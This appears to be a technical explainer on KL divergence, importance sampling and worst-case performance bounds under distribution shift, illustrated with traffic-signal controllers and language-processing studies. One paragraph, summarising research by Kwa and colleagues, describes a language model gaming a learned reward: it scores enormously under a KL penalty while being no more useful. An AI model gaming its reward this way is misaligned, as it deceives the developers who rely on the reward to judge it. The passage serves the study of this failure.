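When the divergence is finite, the required sample size grows roughly as its exponential. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved this in a fairly general setting in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. If L is D(test ‖ train) and the test-to-training density ratio is close to e^L for nearly all test inputs, then those inputs have a total probability of nearly 1 in testing but only about e^−L in training. One therefore has to draw about e^L training inputs to expect one that is typical of testing.

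Their theorem makes this precise in both directions. With n = e^(L+t) training inputs, for any t ≥ 0, the average absolute error of the estimate is at most

S × (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr[ln ratio > L + t/2]),

where S is the root-mean-square loss under test conditions and the probability is over test inputs. With only n = e^(L−t) inputs, reweighting probably fails even if the loss is 1 for every input, so that the right answer is simply 1. The probability that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is at most

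e^(−t/2) + Pr[ln ratio ≤ L − t/2]/(1 − δ).

Several conditions have to hold:

- Every input that occurs in testing must have a positive training probability.
- The training inputs must be independent draws.
- The density ratios must be known, at least up to a constant factor. (A second theorem covers the version that divides by the total weight.)
- The logarithm of the ratio must not vary much between test inputs compared with L. Otherwise the upper and lower figures are too far apart to be useful.

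The last condition tends to hold when each input consists of many independent parts. Chatterjee and Diaconis use binomial distributions as an example, which also describe the number of light and heavy moments in an episode. If each input is an episode of 50 independent moments, each moment contributes 0.5 ln 0.625 + 0.5 ln 2.5 = 0.223 nats, so L is 11.2 and e^L is about 70,000 episodes. Swapping the two distributions, so that training is half light and half heavy and testing is 80% light, reduces e^L to about 15,000.

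The estimate of e^L samples is imprecise. Across test episodes, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 4.9, so one standard deviation either side of L corresponds to sample sizes from about 500 to 9 million. For longer episodes, L grows in proportion to the number of moments, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. The uncertainty therefore shrinks relative to L, but the required sample becomes too large to obtain. For an hour with 1,973 independently drawn vehicles, D(test ‖ train) between Orem's evening and morning shares is 528 nats, which implies a sample of about 10²²⁹ simulated morning hours.

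Even e^L samples may not be enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for estimating an event's probability over a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The estimate converges if and only if the density ratio of a random test input in which the event occurs, divided by the event's probability, becomes negligible relative to the sample size. For an event that always occurs, this quantity is just the density ratio. About 44% of the 50-moment test episodes have a density ratio above 70,000, so a sample of that size would still represent the test distribution badly. Beh and colleagues also show that when the fluctuations in the logarithm of the density ratio have no upper limit, the sample must exceed e^L by a factor whose logarithm is much larger than those fluctuations.

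A more traditional calculation uses the variance of the weights, which equals the chi-square divergence, and gives far larger sample sizes. The chi-square divergence is the density ratio averaged over test inputs, minus 1. For the 50-moment episodes, the divergence is about 4.9 billion. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the exponential of the KL divergence never exceeds the chi-square divergence plus 1, and that the gap between them has no limit. The gap arises because averaging logarithms dampens the effect of rare, very large weights.

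Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the variance-based figure unnecessarily large, but Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, calls the chi-square analysis sharper whenever that divergence is finite. The two positions are compatible because they concern different losses. Sanz-Alonso's requirement covers losses as extreme as the density ratio itself, which is enormous on inputs that were rare in training. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem is useful for losses with a moderate root-mean-square value under test conditions. Average delay over a simulated hour is bounded, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's figure seems more relevant for traffic signals.

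For rare events, such as a queue that blocks the previous junction, even a small absolute error can be large relative to the event's probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then between the test inputs in which the event occurs and all training inputs. If the training and test distributions are the same and the event has a probability of 0.001, this divergence is ln 1,000 and the formula gives 1,000 samples, about the number needed to see the event once.

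More detailed inputs don't always cause exponential growth because, by the chain rule, recording an extra quantity raises the divergence only if that quantity has itself shifted, given the others. In *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference*, González, Elvira and Míguez (2026) study a different use of the method, inferring unknown quantities from observations. They average over the observations that the model would produce and find cases, such as sensors with a limited range, where the error bounds grow only polynomially with the number of unknowns, or not at all.

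### Reweighting in practice

The density ratios usually must also be estimated from data, which adds error. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that a few large ratios can greatly inflate the variance of the result, and uses the data to choose how much to reweight. Capping the weights also reduces variance, but introduces some bias.

The effective sample size is a common check on the damage. It is usually calculated by scaling the weights to add up to 1, then dividing 1 by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 single moments in the light and heavy example, this gives 640. Sanz-Alonso suggests dividing the sample size by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights, which gives 800.

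Neither version detects the unseen category, because every training input in that case has the same weight and both formulas return the full sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly warn against judging convergence by a variance estimated from the same sample, since the inputs that would reveal the problem may be missing from it.

A sound estimate for a controller generally has to reweight whole episodes, because a queue carries over from one moment to the next and the controller's own choices affect it. Reweighting single moments effectively loses only 200 to 360 of every 1,000 samples, but the sample needed to reweight whole episodes grows exponentially with their length. If a simulator is available, running the test traffic in it is far easier.

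D(test ‖ train) therefore measures how much can be learned about test performance from the training data, not how good that performance will be. The two are still loosely connected. The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues trained on one demand pattern settled within about 500 episodes. If D(test ‖ train) per episode is well above ln 500, or 6.2 nats, training probably contained no episode typical of the test conditions. The policy then has to generalise from episodes that partly resemble those conditions, which it may or may not do well.

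### Symmetric alternatives

One way to avoid choosing a direction is to add the two, as the population stability index does, but an empty category can still make the sum infinite. According to *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010), Lin introduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence in 1991 to get around this. It compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

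JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M).

M, the average of P and Q, gives every category at least half the probability that either of them gives it. The ratios P/M and Q/M therefore can't exceed 2, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2019) points out that the divergence reaches this maximum when P and Q have no category in common.

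The table compares the measures, in nats, on the shifts discussed so far.

| Shift from training to testing | D(train ‖ test) | D(test ‖ train) | Sum | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of test inputs are in a new category | 0.105 | infinite | infinite | 0.036 |
| A category with 10% of training inputs disappears | infinite | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 |
| A category grows from 1% to 20% | 0.181 | 0.429 | 0.610 | 0.058 |
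| A category shrinks from 20% to 1% | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.610 | 0.058 |
| Orem, morning to evening | 0.210 | 0.268 | 0.477 | 0.056 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves the numerical problem because it is finite in every row and smoothing hardly affects it. Giving the new category a training probability of 0.001 instead of zero lowers the divergence from 0.036 to 0.033.

But neither symmetric measure can distinguish a new category from one that has disappeared, or growth from shrinkage. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, like D(train ‖ test), is also smaller for the new category than for the ordinary change from morning to evening. Because it is insensitive to smoothing, it barely distinguishes a category with a training probability of 0.001 from one with a probability of zero. This difference matters because a large training set contains some examples of the first category, which reweighting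 can use, but none of the second.

*Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) lists other ways to make KL divergence symmetric. One is the resistor average, whose reciprocal is the sum of the reciprocals of the KL divergences in the two directions. For the new category it equals D(train ‖ test), which is 0.105, because D(test ‖ train) is infinite and its reciprocal is zero.

Sanz-Alonso argues that an asymmetric measure suits importance sampling because the training distribution has to cover the test distribution, but not the reverse. Symmetric measures with an upper limit also give weak requirements on sample size. With both error tolerances in Sanz-Alonso's theorem set to 0.1, the requirement based on total variation distance never exceeds about seven samples, even for distributions that don't overlap at all.

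A symmetric measure works better when neither distribution is the training one. For example, a city might sort fifty junctions into groups with similar traffic before training one controller per group. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is convenient here because it satisfies the triangle inequality, so two junctions that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

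## What a given divergence guarantees about average performance

Reweighting also shows exactly how much a policy's average reward changes under covariate shift. Let w(x) be the density ratio at input x and r(x) the policy's average reward there. The ratio averages 1 over training inputs, so

E_test[r] − E_train[r] = E_train[w r] − E_train[w] E_train[r] = Cov_train(w, r).

The change in average reward is the covariance between the density ratio and the reward, taken over training inputs. For the light and heavy moments in the earlier example, this covariance is 0.8 × (0.625 − 1) × (20 − 28) + 0.2 × (2.5 − 1) × (60 − 28) = 12 seconds, which matches the direct calculation.

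Evolutionary biologists use the same identity, with an organism's relative fitness in place of the ratio and a trait in place of the reward. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) derives it with a second term for changes in the trait itself, weighted by fitness. For a policy, that term is the concept shift, which added 5 seconds in the earlier example.

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Here the correlation between ratio and delay is 1, the ratio's standard deviation is 0.75 and the delay's is 16 seconds, so the covariance is again 12 seconds. KL divergence depends only on how uneven the ratio is. For instance, D(test ‖ train) is the training average of w ln w, where w is the ratio. KL divergence therefore doesn't depend on how much the reward varies, or on whether the inputs that became more common have high or low rewards.

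Suppose four kinds of input are equally common in training, with delays of 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. In testing, their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in some order. D(test ‖ train) is 0.106 nats in every order, but the average delay depends on the order. If the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the shortest delay to the longest, the average falls from 35 seconds to 30. It rises to 40 if that order is reversed, and stays at 35 if the shares are 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%.

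The divergence alone can't predict whether average reward will rise or fall, but a small divergence limits how much it can change. The ratio of test to training density is then close to 1 nearly everywhere, so it can't covary much with a reward of limited range.

### Pinsker's inequality

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average changes most if the reward is 1 on every input that became more common and 0 on the rest. The change then equals the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality relates this distance to the KL divergence:

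|change in average reward| ≤ TV ≤ √(D/2).

To prove it, merge the categories into two groups, those that became more common and those that didn't. Merging leaves the total variation distance unchanged and can't raise the divergence, so the two-group case is enough. If the first group has probability a under one distribution and b under the other, the claim is that

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≥ 2(a − b)².

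At a = b, both sides and their first derivatives in a are zero. The second derivative of the left side is 1/[a(1 − a)], which is at least 4, and that of the right side is exactly 4, so the left side is never smaller than the right. Because total variation distance is symmetric, the inequality holds for both D(train ‖ test) and D(test ‖ train).

A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in average reward to 0.10, and 0.12 nats limits it to 0.245. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence, dividing the divergence by 100 divides the bound only by 10. Even 0.0002 nats therefore allows a change of 0.01, or one percentage point if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With eight categories, sampling noise alone adds more than 0.0002 nats to the plug-in estimate if the sample has fewer than 17,500 vehicles.

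A better proof could not remove the square root, because when the two distributions are nearly equal, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in probabilities, while the change in average reward is proportional to the change in probabilities. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, describes the square root of the KL divergence as the correct scale for the first-order effect of a wrong model.

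For rewards with a different range, the bound is multiplied by that range. At 2 nats, the bound equals the whole range, so it rules nothing out. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) lists an alternative for large divergences, which is 1 − ½e^−D for rewards between 0 and 1. This alternative stays below 1 but is 0.93 at 2 nats.

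Anyone who has both lists of probabilities can calculate the total variation distance directly instead of bounding it with Pinsker's inequality. For the two peaks in Orem, the distance is 0.237, while the bound from D(AM ‖ PM) is 0.324. The inequality is more useful when only the divergence is available, or for reasoning about all shifts up to a given divergence.

The divergence also limits how far the old policy can fall short of a retrained one. At each input, the retrained policy's reward minus the old policy's lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2. If the old policy was the best possible one for the training inputs, this difference averages zero or less in training. It can therefore average at most 2 × TV in testing, which is at most √(2D), or 0.20 when D is 0.02 nats.

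### The worst case for a particular policy

Pinsker's inequality gives the same bound for every policy, although one that performs almost equally well on all inputs has little to lose from a shift. A sharper bound uses the policy's own costs. Let c(x) be the cost at input x, such as the delay. Among all test distributions with D(test ‖ train) ≤ δ, the highest average cost is

max E_test[c] = min over α > 0 of {α ln E_train[e^(c/α)] + αδ}.

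Computing the left side directly requires a search over all nearby distributions, while the right side, its "dual" form, requires only the distribution of costs in training and a search over one number, α.

The derivation is short. For any α, define a tilted distribution that multiplies each training probability by e^(c(x)/α) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The divergence of the test distribution from this tilted one can't be negative. Writing it out gives

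0 ≤ D(test ‖ tilted) = D(test ‖ train) − E_test[c]/α + ln E_train[e^(c/α)],

and rearranging shows that E_test[c] is at most the expression in the braces. Equality holds when the test distribution is itself the tilted one and its divergence from training is exactly δ. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, prove that some distribution within the allowed divergence attains the bound, so nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the shift. If δ is large enough to move all the probability onto the most expensive inputs, the worst case is simply their cost.

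When δ is small, the largest possible increase is approximately

σ√(2δ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost in training. To see this, replace the logarithm by its leading terms, which turns the expression in braces into the mean plus σ²/(2α) + αδ, and minimise over α. Lam derives the next term too, κδ/(3σ²), where κ is the average cubed deviation of the cost from its mean. That term is positive if costs have a long upper tail.

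In the light and heavy example, δ is 0.223 nats and σ is 16 seconds. The approximation gives an increase of 10.7 seconds, or 12.5 with Lam's correction. The true worst case is 12 seconds, the same as the increase that occurred, because with only two kinds of moment the average can rise only if heavy ones become more common. Pinsker's inequality, with a range of 40 seconds, gives an upper bound of 13.4 seconds. This is close to the approximation because the delays are well spread over their range. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½, and putting σ = ½ into the approximation σ√(2δ) gives √(δ/2), which is Pinsker's bound for those rewards.

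The formula doesn't apply to D(train ‖ test). If that divergence is at most 0.05 nats, up to 4.9% of test inputs can still belong to categories that never appeared in training, and the loss on those inputs could be anything. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, calculate a worst case for this direction, but they assume that the loss is continuous on a closed and bounded set of inputs, which guarantees that the loss has a maximum.

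### Rare failures and costly inputs

The gap between a small divergence and a small change in performance is widest for rare events. Suppose a controller fails on 1% of training inputs, where failing might mean letting a queue block the previous junction. At 0.05 nats, the failure rate can reach 5.5%, since

0.055 ln(0.055/0.01) + 0.945 ln(0.945/0.99) = 0.050.

The same calculation for other failure rates, again at 0.05 nats, gives:

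| Failure rate in training | Worst case in testing | Factor | Worst case according to σ√(2δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 2.1 | 19.5% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 23 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 129 | 0.3% |

When a policy's failure rate in training is ten times lower, its worst-case failure rate is also lower, but by less than a factor of ten. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% in training reduces the worst case by less than half. The small-δ approximation becomes too optimistic as failures become rarer, because it assumes small relative changes in probability, and a rare failure can become 23 times more likely while adding little to the divergence. Pinsker's inequality overestimates the worst case, allowing an increase of 15.8 percentage points in every row.

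Costs make this worse. Suppose one kind of input costs 1,000 and every other kind costs 1. If the expensive kind goes from 0.1% of cases to 1%, then

D(test ‖ train) = 0.01 ln 10 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats.

That divergence is about a nineteenth of D(test ‖ train) for a move from Orem's morning peak to its evening peak, and D(train ‖ test) is smaller still, at 0.007 nats. Yet the average cost rises from 2.0 to 11.0. The approximation σ√(2δ) predicts an increase of 5.3, but the actual increase is 9.0.

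### Heavy tails

If the cost on training inputs has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, then no KL divergence above zero guarantees an upper limit on the average cost on test inputs. For example, if the training cost exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, its average is 2, but the average test cost can be arbitrarily large.

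Suppose that, for some very large t, the probability of a cost above t rises to 100/t, while the relative probabilities of the costs above t stay the same. Those costs average 2t, so they contribute 200 to the overall average, which becomes about 202. The divergence is roughly (100/t) ln(100t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. It is below 0.002 nats at t = 1 million and about 0.0000024 nats at t = 1 billion. The worst-case formula gives an infinite bound because the average of e^(c/α) is infinite for every α.

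The same trick fails with an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^−t. Raising that probability to 100/t takes a divergence of about (100/t) × t = 100 nats however large t is, because extreme costs are so rare in training that making them even slightly common requires a large divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution as close as desired in KL divergence with an average as high as desired. For light-tailed distributions, a bounded divergence keeps the average bounded, and the difference in averages goes to zero as the divergence does.

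Kwa and colleagues consider language models trained on a reward that a second model has learned from human ratings. Developers commonly penalise the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, hoping that the learned reward stays accurate for models close to the original. The shift is in the model's outputs rather than its inputs, but the mathematics is the same. If the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous reward while staying very close to the original and being no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found reward distributions consistent with light tails, so the problem may not be common in practice.

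Losses over a finite list of categories can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because none exceeds the largest loss on the list. Delay within a simulated hour is also bounded. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded distribution can behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters, and a guarantee that delay won't exceed one hour isn't much use to a traffic engineer.

### Judging a policy by its worst case

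Distributionally robust optimisation uses the worst-case formula to evaluate and choose policies. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) applies it to contextual bandits, decision problems in which a policy observes some facts about a case, chooses one action and receives a reward for that action alone. The paper defines a policy's robust value as its lowest average reward over all distributions with D(test ‖ train) ≤ δ. The divergence covers contexts and rewards together, so it allows for concept shift as well as covariate shift.

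They estimate this value from old data in which another policy chose actions at random with known probabilities. They keep the cases where the old action is the one the new policy would choose, weight each by the inverse of that action's probability, and put the weighted rewards into the dual formula. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n cases. In one of their simulated problems, a policy trained for δ = 0.2 had a robust value of 0.216 at 0.02 nats, 0.117 at 0.2 and 0.065 at 0.4. Robust training improved the guarantee only slightly, since a conventionally trained policy had a robust value of 0.113 at 0.2 nats.

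Their real data come from an experiment on 180,002 Michigan voters before the August 2006 primary election. Each household received either nothing or one of four letters encouraging people to vote, the strongest of which threatened to tell neighbours whether the recipients had voted. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty between 0.30 and 0.38 that rose with the social pressure of the action. They left out each of 101 cities in turn, trained small decision trees on the rest and scored them on the omitted city.

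To choose δ, Blanchet and colleagues randomly split the training cities 80/20 a hundred times and estimated the divergence of the smaller group from the larger each time. By the chain rule, each estimate is the sum of a term for the voters' characteristics and a term for how voters respond. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2 nats. This is a sensible way to get a plausible value, but it probably understates how much a single city can differ from the rest, because pooling several cities averages out some of their differences. Blanchet and colleagues call their choice of δ more managerial than scientific.

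Robust training helped mainly in the worst cities. The 5th percentile of the scores was −0.110 for the ordinary policy, −0.079 for δ = 0.2 and −0.068 for δ = 0.4, while average scores were similar. The standard deviation across cities fell from 0.099 to 0.090 and 0.086 respectively. Part of that fall may come from the scoring method. The experiment assigned each type of letter with probability 1/9 and no letter with probability 5/9, so cases with a letter get five times the weight, and a policy that sends fewer letters gets a less noisy score.

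The robust policies did send fewer letters. An example tree for δ = 0.4 sent letters to almost no one, and sending nothing gives the least variable reward. Robust policies tend this way because, for small δ, the worst case is roughly the average cost plus σ√(2δ), so a larger δ puts more weight on reducing the spread. If δ is too large, the policy's results are very predictable but not very good. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) describes robust optimisation in general as this kind of trade-off between average cost and spread.

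### The smallest harmful shift

Few people have a feel for whether 0.2 nats is a lot. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by asking the reverse question. An analyst states the highest acceptable average cost, y, and calculates the smallest D(test ‖ train) that could bring the average up to it. They call this the policy's stability:

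I(y) = max over λ of {λy − ln E_train[e^(λc)]}.

For a failure rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, the stability is 0.041 nats. If costs follow an exponential distribution, doubling the average takes a divergence of at least 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307 nats. For a limit y only slightly above the current average μ, the stability is approximately (y − μ)²/(2σ²), which is the σ√(2δ) rule solved for δ.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the idea on a queue with one server and three job types, where a job's cost grows with the square of its time in the system. They compared a policy learned by reinforcement learning, a simple rule that serves the job with the highest product of service rate and current marginal cost, and a rule that serves jobs in order of arrival. The limit was about twice the learned policy's average cost.

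| Policy | Average cost | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Order of arrival | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The learned policy had the lowest cost under training conditions, but the simple rule was slightly more stable, by a margin that grew with higher limits. The simple rule proved more robust than the learned policy, as its stability had suggested, in later simulations of five specific changes, including a sudden rise in arrivals, a gradual slowdown in service and cyclical demand. The difference in stability was only 0.011 nats, though, and gave little indication of how large the later differences in cost would be.

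The second test used survey data on low-income Americans to predict who had recently seen a doctor. Three models trained on 2015 data had error rates of 14.9% to 15.3%. With a limit of 44% and only ten core variables allowed to shift, stability was 0.64 nats for gradient-boosted trees, 0.71 for a random forest and 0.97 for logistic regression. On data up to 2018, the boosted trees became much worse and the other two held steady. Stability therefore identified the fragile model, which the error rates had not. But the random forest and logistic regression performed about equally well in later years, even though their stability differed by 0.26 nats, compared with 0.07 between the random forest and the boosted trees.

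Like other worst-case measures, stability can exaggerate the risk from real shifts. The smallest harmful shift makes high-cost cases more common in exactly the most damaging proportions. Real changes rarely do that, so a policy with low stability may never encounter the shift that would harm it. High stability is more informative, since every shift smaller than I(y) leaves the average cost below y.

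Estimating stability also gets harder as the limit rises, because the estimate depends more on rare, high-loss cases. For losses with roughly exponential tails, Namkoong and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n for moderate limits but more slowly for high ones, and that no estimator can avoid the slower rate.

### How divergence adds up over an episode

If the inputs at T steps are independent and each step contributes δ nats, the episode's divergence is Tδ. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance between training and test episodes by √(Tδ/2), which grows with T. For the episodes of 50 light or heavy moments, the divergence is 11.2 nats and the bound is about 2.37. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't limit the change in an episode's average, although a single moment's average can't rise by more than 12 seconds.

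Katsoulakis and colleagues show that the worst-case bound doesn't have this problem. The average cost over T independent steps has a standard deviation of σ/√T, so the approximate bound is

(σ/√T) × √(2Tδ) = σ√(2δ),

whatever the length of the episode. For the 50 moments this is 10.7 seconds, the same as for one.

The cancellation works for averages but not for events counted once per episode, such as a queue ever blocking the previous junction. Their variance doesn't shrink with T, so the guarantee depends on the divergence of the whole episode. If blocking occurs in 1% of training hours, a divergence of 0.05 nats per hour, or 0.00004 nats for each of 1,236 vehicles, allows a rate of up to 5.5% in test hours. The divergence between Orem's morning and evening peaks is 528 nats per hour if vehicles are assumed independent, which allows any blocking rate.

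Queues also carry delay from one step to the next. Lam accounts for this by using an input's total effect on the episode instead of its immediate effect. Let g(x) be the sum, over all steps, of the expected total delay in the episode given that input x occurs at that step. The largest increase in expected total delay is then about √(2δ) times the standard deviation of g, where δ is the divergence per step. Suppose a step with heavy traffic adds 40 seconds of delay immediately and another 5 seconds in each of the next eight steps. Its total effect is 80 seconds instead of 40, and the bound on the increase in average delay doubles, although the divergence hasn't changed. A controller that clears queues quickly therefore has a better guarantee against the same shift in traffic.

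### Conditions for a valid guarantee

All the bounds that start from an input divergence require covariate shift. Measuring the divergence over inputs and outcomes together, as in the voting study, removes this requirement, but calculating it then requires data on outcomes as well as records of inputs, such as traffic counts.

A bound calculated from categories also assumes that each category's average reward stays the same, so inputs within a category must either have similar rewards or keep their proportions. The eight movement shares at a junction leave out the amount and timing of traffic, so a bound calculated from them doesn't strictly apply to the delay a controller causes.

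Finally, applying the worst-case formula requires knowing the divergence and the distribution of costs. The plug-in estimate of the divergence tends to be too high, which makes the result more cautious, but the estimated costs can be far too low. In the example with costs of 1 and 1,000, a training sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% probability of containing no case with a cost of 1,000. The formula then returns 1 for every δ, because every cost in the sample is 1, while the true average in testing is 11.

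## Studies that used KL divergence to predict performance

Worst-case bounds tend to exaggerate the risk from real shifts, so only experiments can show how well KL divergence predicts performance in ordinary conditions. Language processing researchers were running such experiments about fifteen years before researchers applied the idea to learned traffic signals.

### Word frequencies and tagging accuracy

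A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a text with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. It learns from labelled text and usually makes more mistakes on text of a different kind. Van Asch and Daelemans (2010), in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*, tried to predict a tagger's accuracy from word frequencies alone. They divided the British National Corpus into nine subject areas, such as arts, commerce and applied science, then trained three taggers on each area and tested them on every other area, which gave 72 pairs of training and test text. The KL divergence for each pair compares the two texts' word distributions, where a word's probability is its share of the text.

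The study compared several measures to find the one whose plot against accuracy was closest to a straight line. The best was a Rényi divergence, which has a parameter α and becomes KL divergence at α = 1. At the best value, α = 0.99, it is nearly KL divergence but stays finite when a word is missing from one of the texts. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.91 for a tagger that gives each word its most common label, and 0.93 for both of the more sophisticated taggers.

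For the most accurate tagger, the best and worst results were 4.93 percentage points apart, while the 95% prediction interval for a new pair averaged only 1.59 points wide. The fitted line could therefore forecast performance with a known margin of error. But fitting it required labelled text from many areas, and Van Asch and Daelemans warn that the linear relation disappears for algorithms that learn too little from their training text.

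Van Asch and Daelemans (2013), in *An analytical approach to similarity measure selection for self-training*, repeated the experiment for one tagger with KL divergence itself, in the direction D(test ‖ train). The squared correlation was 0.986. They calculated it separately for each of the nine test areas, over the eight possible training areas, and averaged the results. The test text is the same within each calculation, so differences in difficulty between test texts can't affect the correlation.

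The same experiment included two cruder measures. The proportion of distinct test words that never occurred in training had a squared correlation of 0.874 with accuracy, compared with 0.051 for the proportion of distinct training words that never occurred in testing. New words hurt the tagger, while the absence of training words from the test data hardly affected it, as one would expect from the difference between D(test ‖ train) and D(train ‖ test).

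The smoothing probably helped too. Van Asch and Daelemans gave each word missing from the training text a probability of 2⁻⁵². A missing word that makes up one in 100,000 words of the test text contributes about 35 bits times its share of that text, whereas a word that is twice as frequent in the test text as in the training text contributes 1 bit times its share. If 5% of the test text consists of such missing words, they add about 1.8 bits, and the divergences in the experiment ran from roughly 2 to 7 bits. Much of the divergence was therefore a weighted count of unfamiliar words, which a tagger has little information about.

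The relation was much weaker in a broader comparison. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) examined 130 pairs of training and test domains with a neural network pretrained on a large body of general text. The correlation between KL divergence and the performance drop was 0.394 for part-of-speech tagging, 0.384 for finding names in a text, and 0.715 for judging whether a review is positive. If these are ordinary linear correlations, KL divergence accounts for about 15% of the variation in the performance drop for the first two tasks and about half for the third.

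None of the twelve measures Kashyap and colleagues compared was best at all three tasks, and KL divergence was within 0.12 of the best one each time, so an unusually bad choice of measure doesn't explain the weak results. One likely reason for them is that earlier training had already included most words, so a word missing from the network's last round of training was usually not new to it. Kashyap and colleagues also kept only the 10,000 most frequent words, which removed most of the rare ones that may have driven the earlier result.

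### Drops and gaps in seven language tasks

These studies compared divergence with accuracy or with the performance drop. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) also measured the gap between the original model and a retrained one in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, which covered more than 14,000 shifts, 21 models and seven tasks. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word distributions because Kashyap and colleagues had found it a good predictor on average. The table gives their rank correlations for models trained further on labelled text from one domain. "Difficulty" is the score of a model trained and tested in the old domain minus the score of one trained and tested in the new domain.

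| Task | Average drop (points) | Divergence and drop | Divergence and gap | Difficulty and drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment towards particular features | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Writing titles | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Summarising | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
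| Writing questions | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Answering questions | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence tracks the gap better than the drop in every task, though sometimes only barely. This is because the drop equals the gap plus the difference in difficulty. If moving from books to films makes the task five points harder, moving from films to books makes it five points easier, but the divergence is the same both ways. A symmetric measure therefore can't predict the difference in difficulty across experiments that include both directions. That difference makes up most of the drop in five of the seven tasks.

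Even the correlation with the gap was below 0.2 in four tasks. In three of those, the average drop was under one point, so there was little for any measure to predict. For large language models that saw only a few examples from the old domain in their prompt, no correlation with the gap exceeded 0.26.

### From words to traffic movements

In 2025, Ozan Tonguz and Federico Taschin applied KL divergence to road junctions in *On the Measurement of Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, a tutorial and case study in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. They used traffic movements in place of words and treated each movement's share as its probability. Taschin and colleagues say they know of no other earlier work specifically about measuring distribution shift in learned traffic control.

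A related 2020 method, GeneraLight, generates varied traffic for training and compares scenarios by the complete routes that vehicles take. As Taschin and Tonguz point out, two sets of routes can look very different and still produce the same turning flows at a junction, and using movement shares avoids this problem.

Taschin and colleagues then used the divergence to study MetaLight, a method for producing controllers that adapt quickly. MetaLight trains a network to do well after a few further updates in a new scenario, whereas ordinary training optimizes performance in the training scenarios. It repeatedly adapts a starting network to individual training scenarios, checks the results on fresh data, and changes the starting network so that the next adaptation works better. Adapting the finished network to a new junction took about two minutes, compared with about two hours for training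 a new controller.

The synthetic part of the study used 25 training scenarios, made up of five versions of each of five demand patterns. Total traffic ranged from 20% below the original to 20% above it. Each movement also varied at random by up to 20%, and arrivals were random over the hour. Three test scenarios had larger changes in the shares, and two had smaller changes but 30% more traffic. The average travel times, in seconds, were as follows.

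| Test scenario | Vehicles | MetaLight | Controller trained for the scenario | Unadapted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,303 | 97 | 79 | 85 |
| 2 | 1,344 | 96 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,314 | 101 | 96 | 106 |
| 4 | 1,758 | 116 | 110 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,691 | 153 | 147 | 245 |

The caption in the paper assigns the vehicle counts to the five training patterns, but the text assigns them to the test scenarios. The counts fit the text, because Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same shares as 2 and 3 and about 30% more vehicles, as planned for the tests. The published total for Scenario 1 is 1,313, but its movements add up to 1,303.

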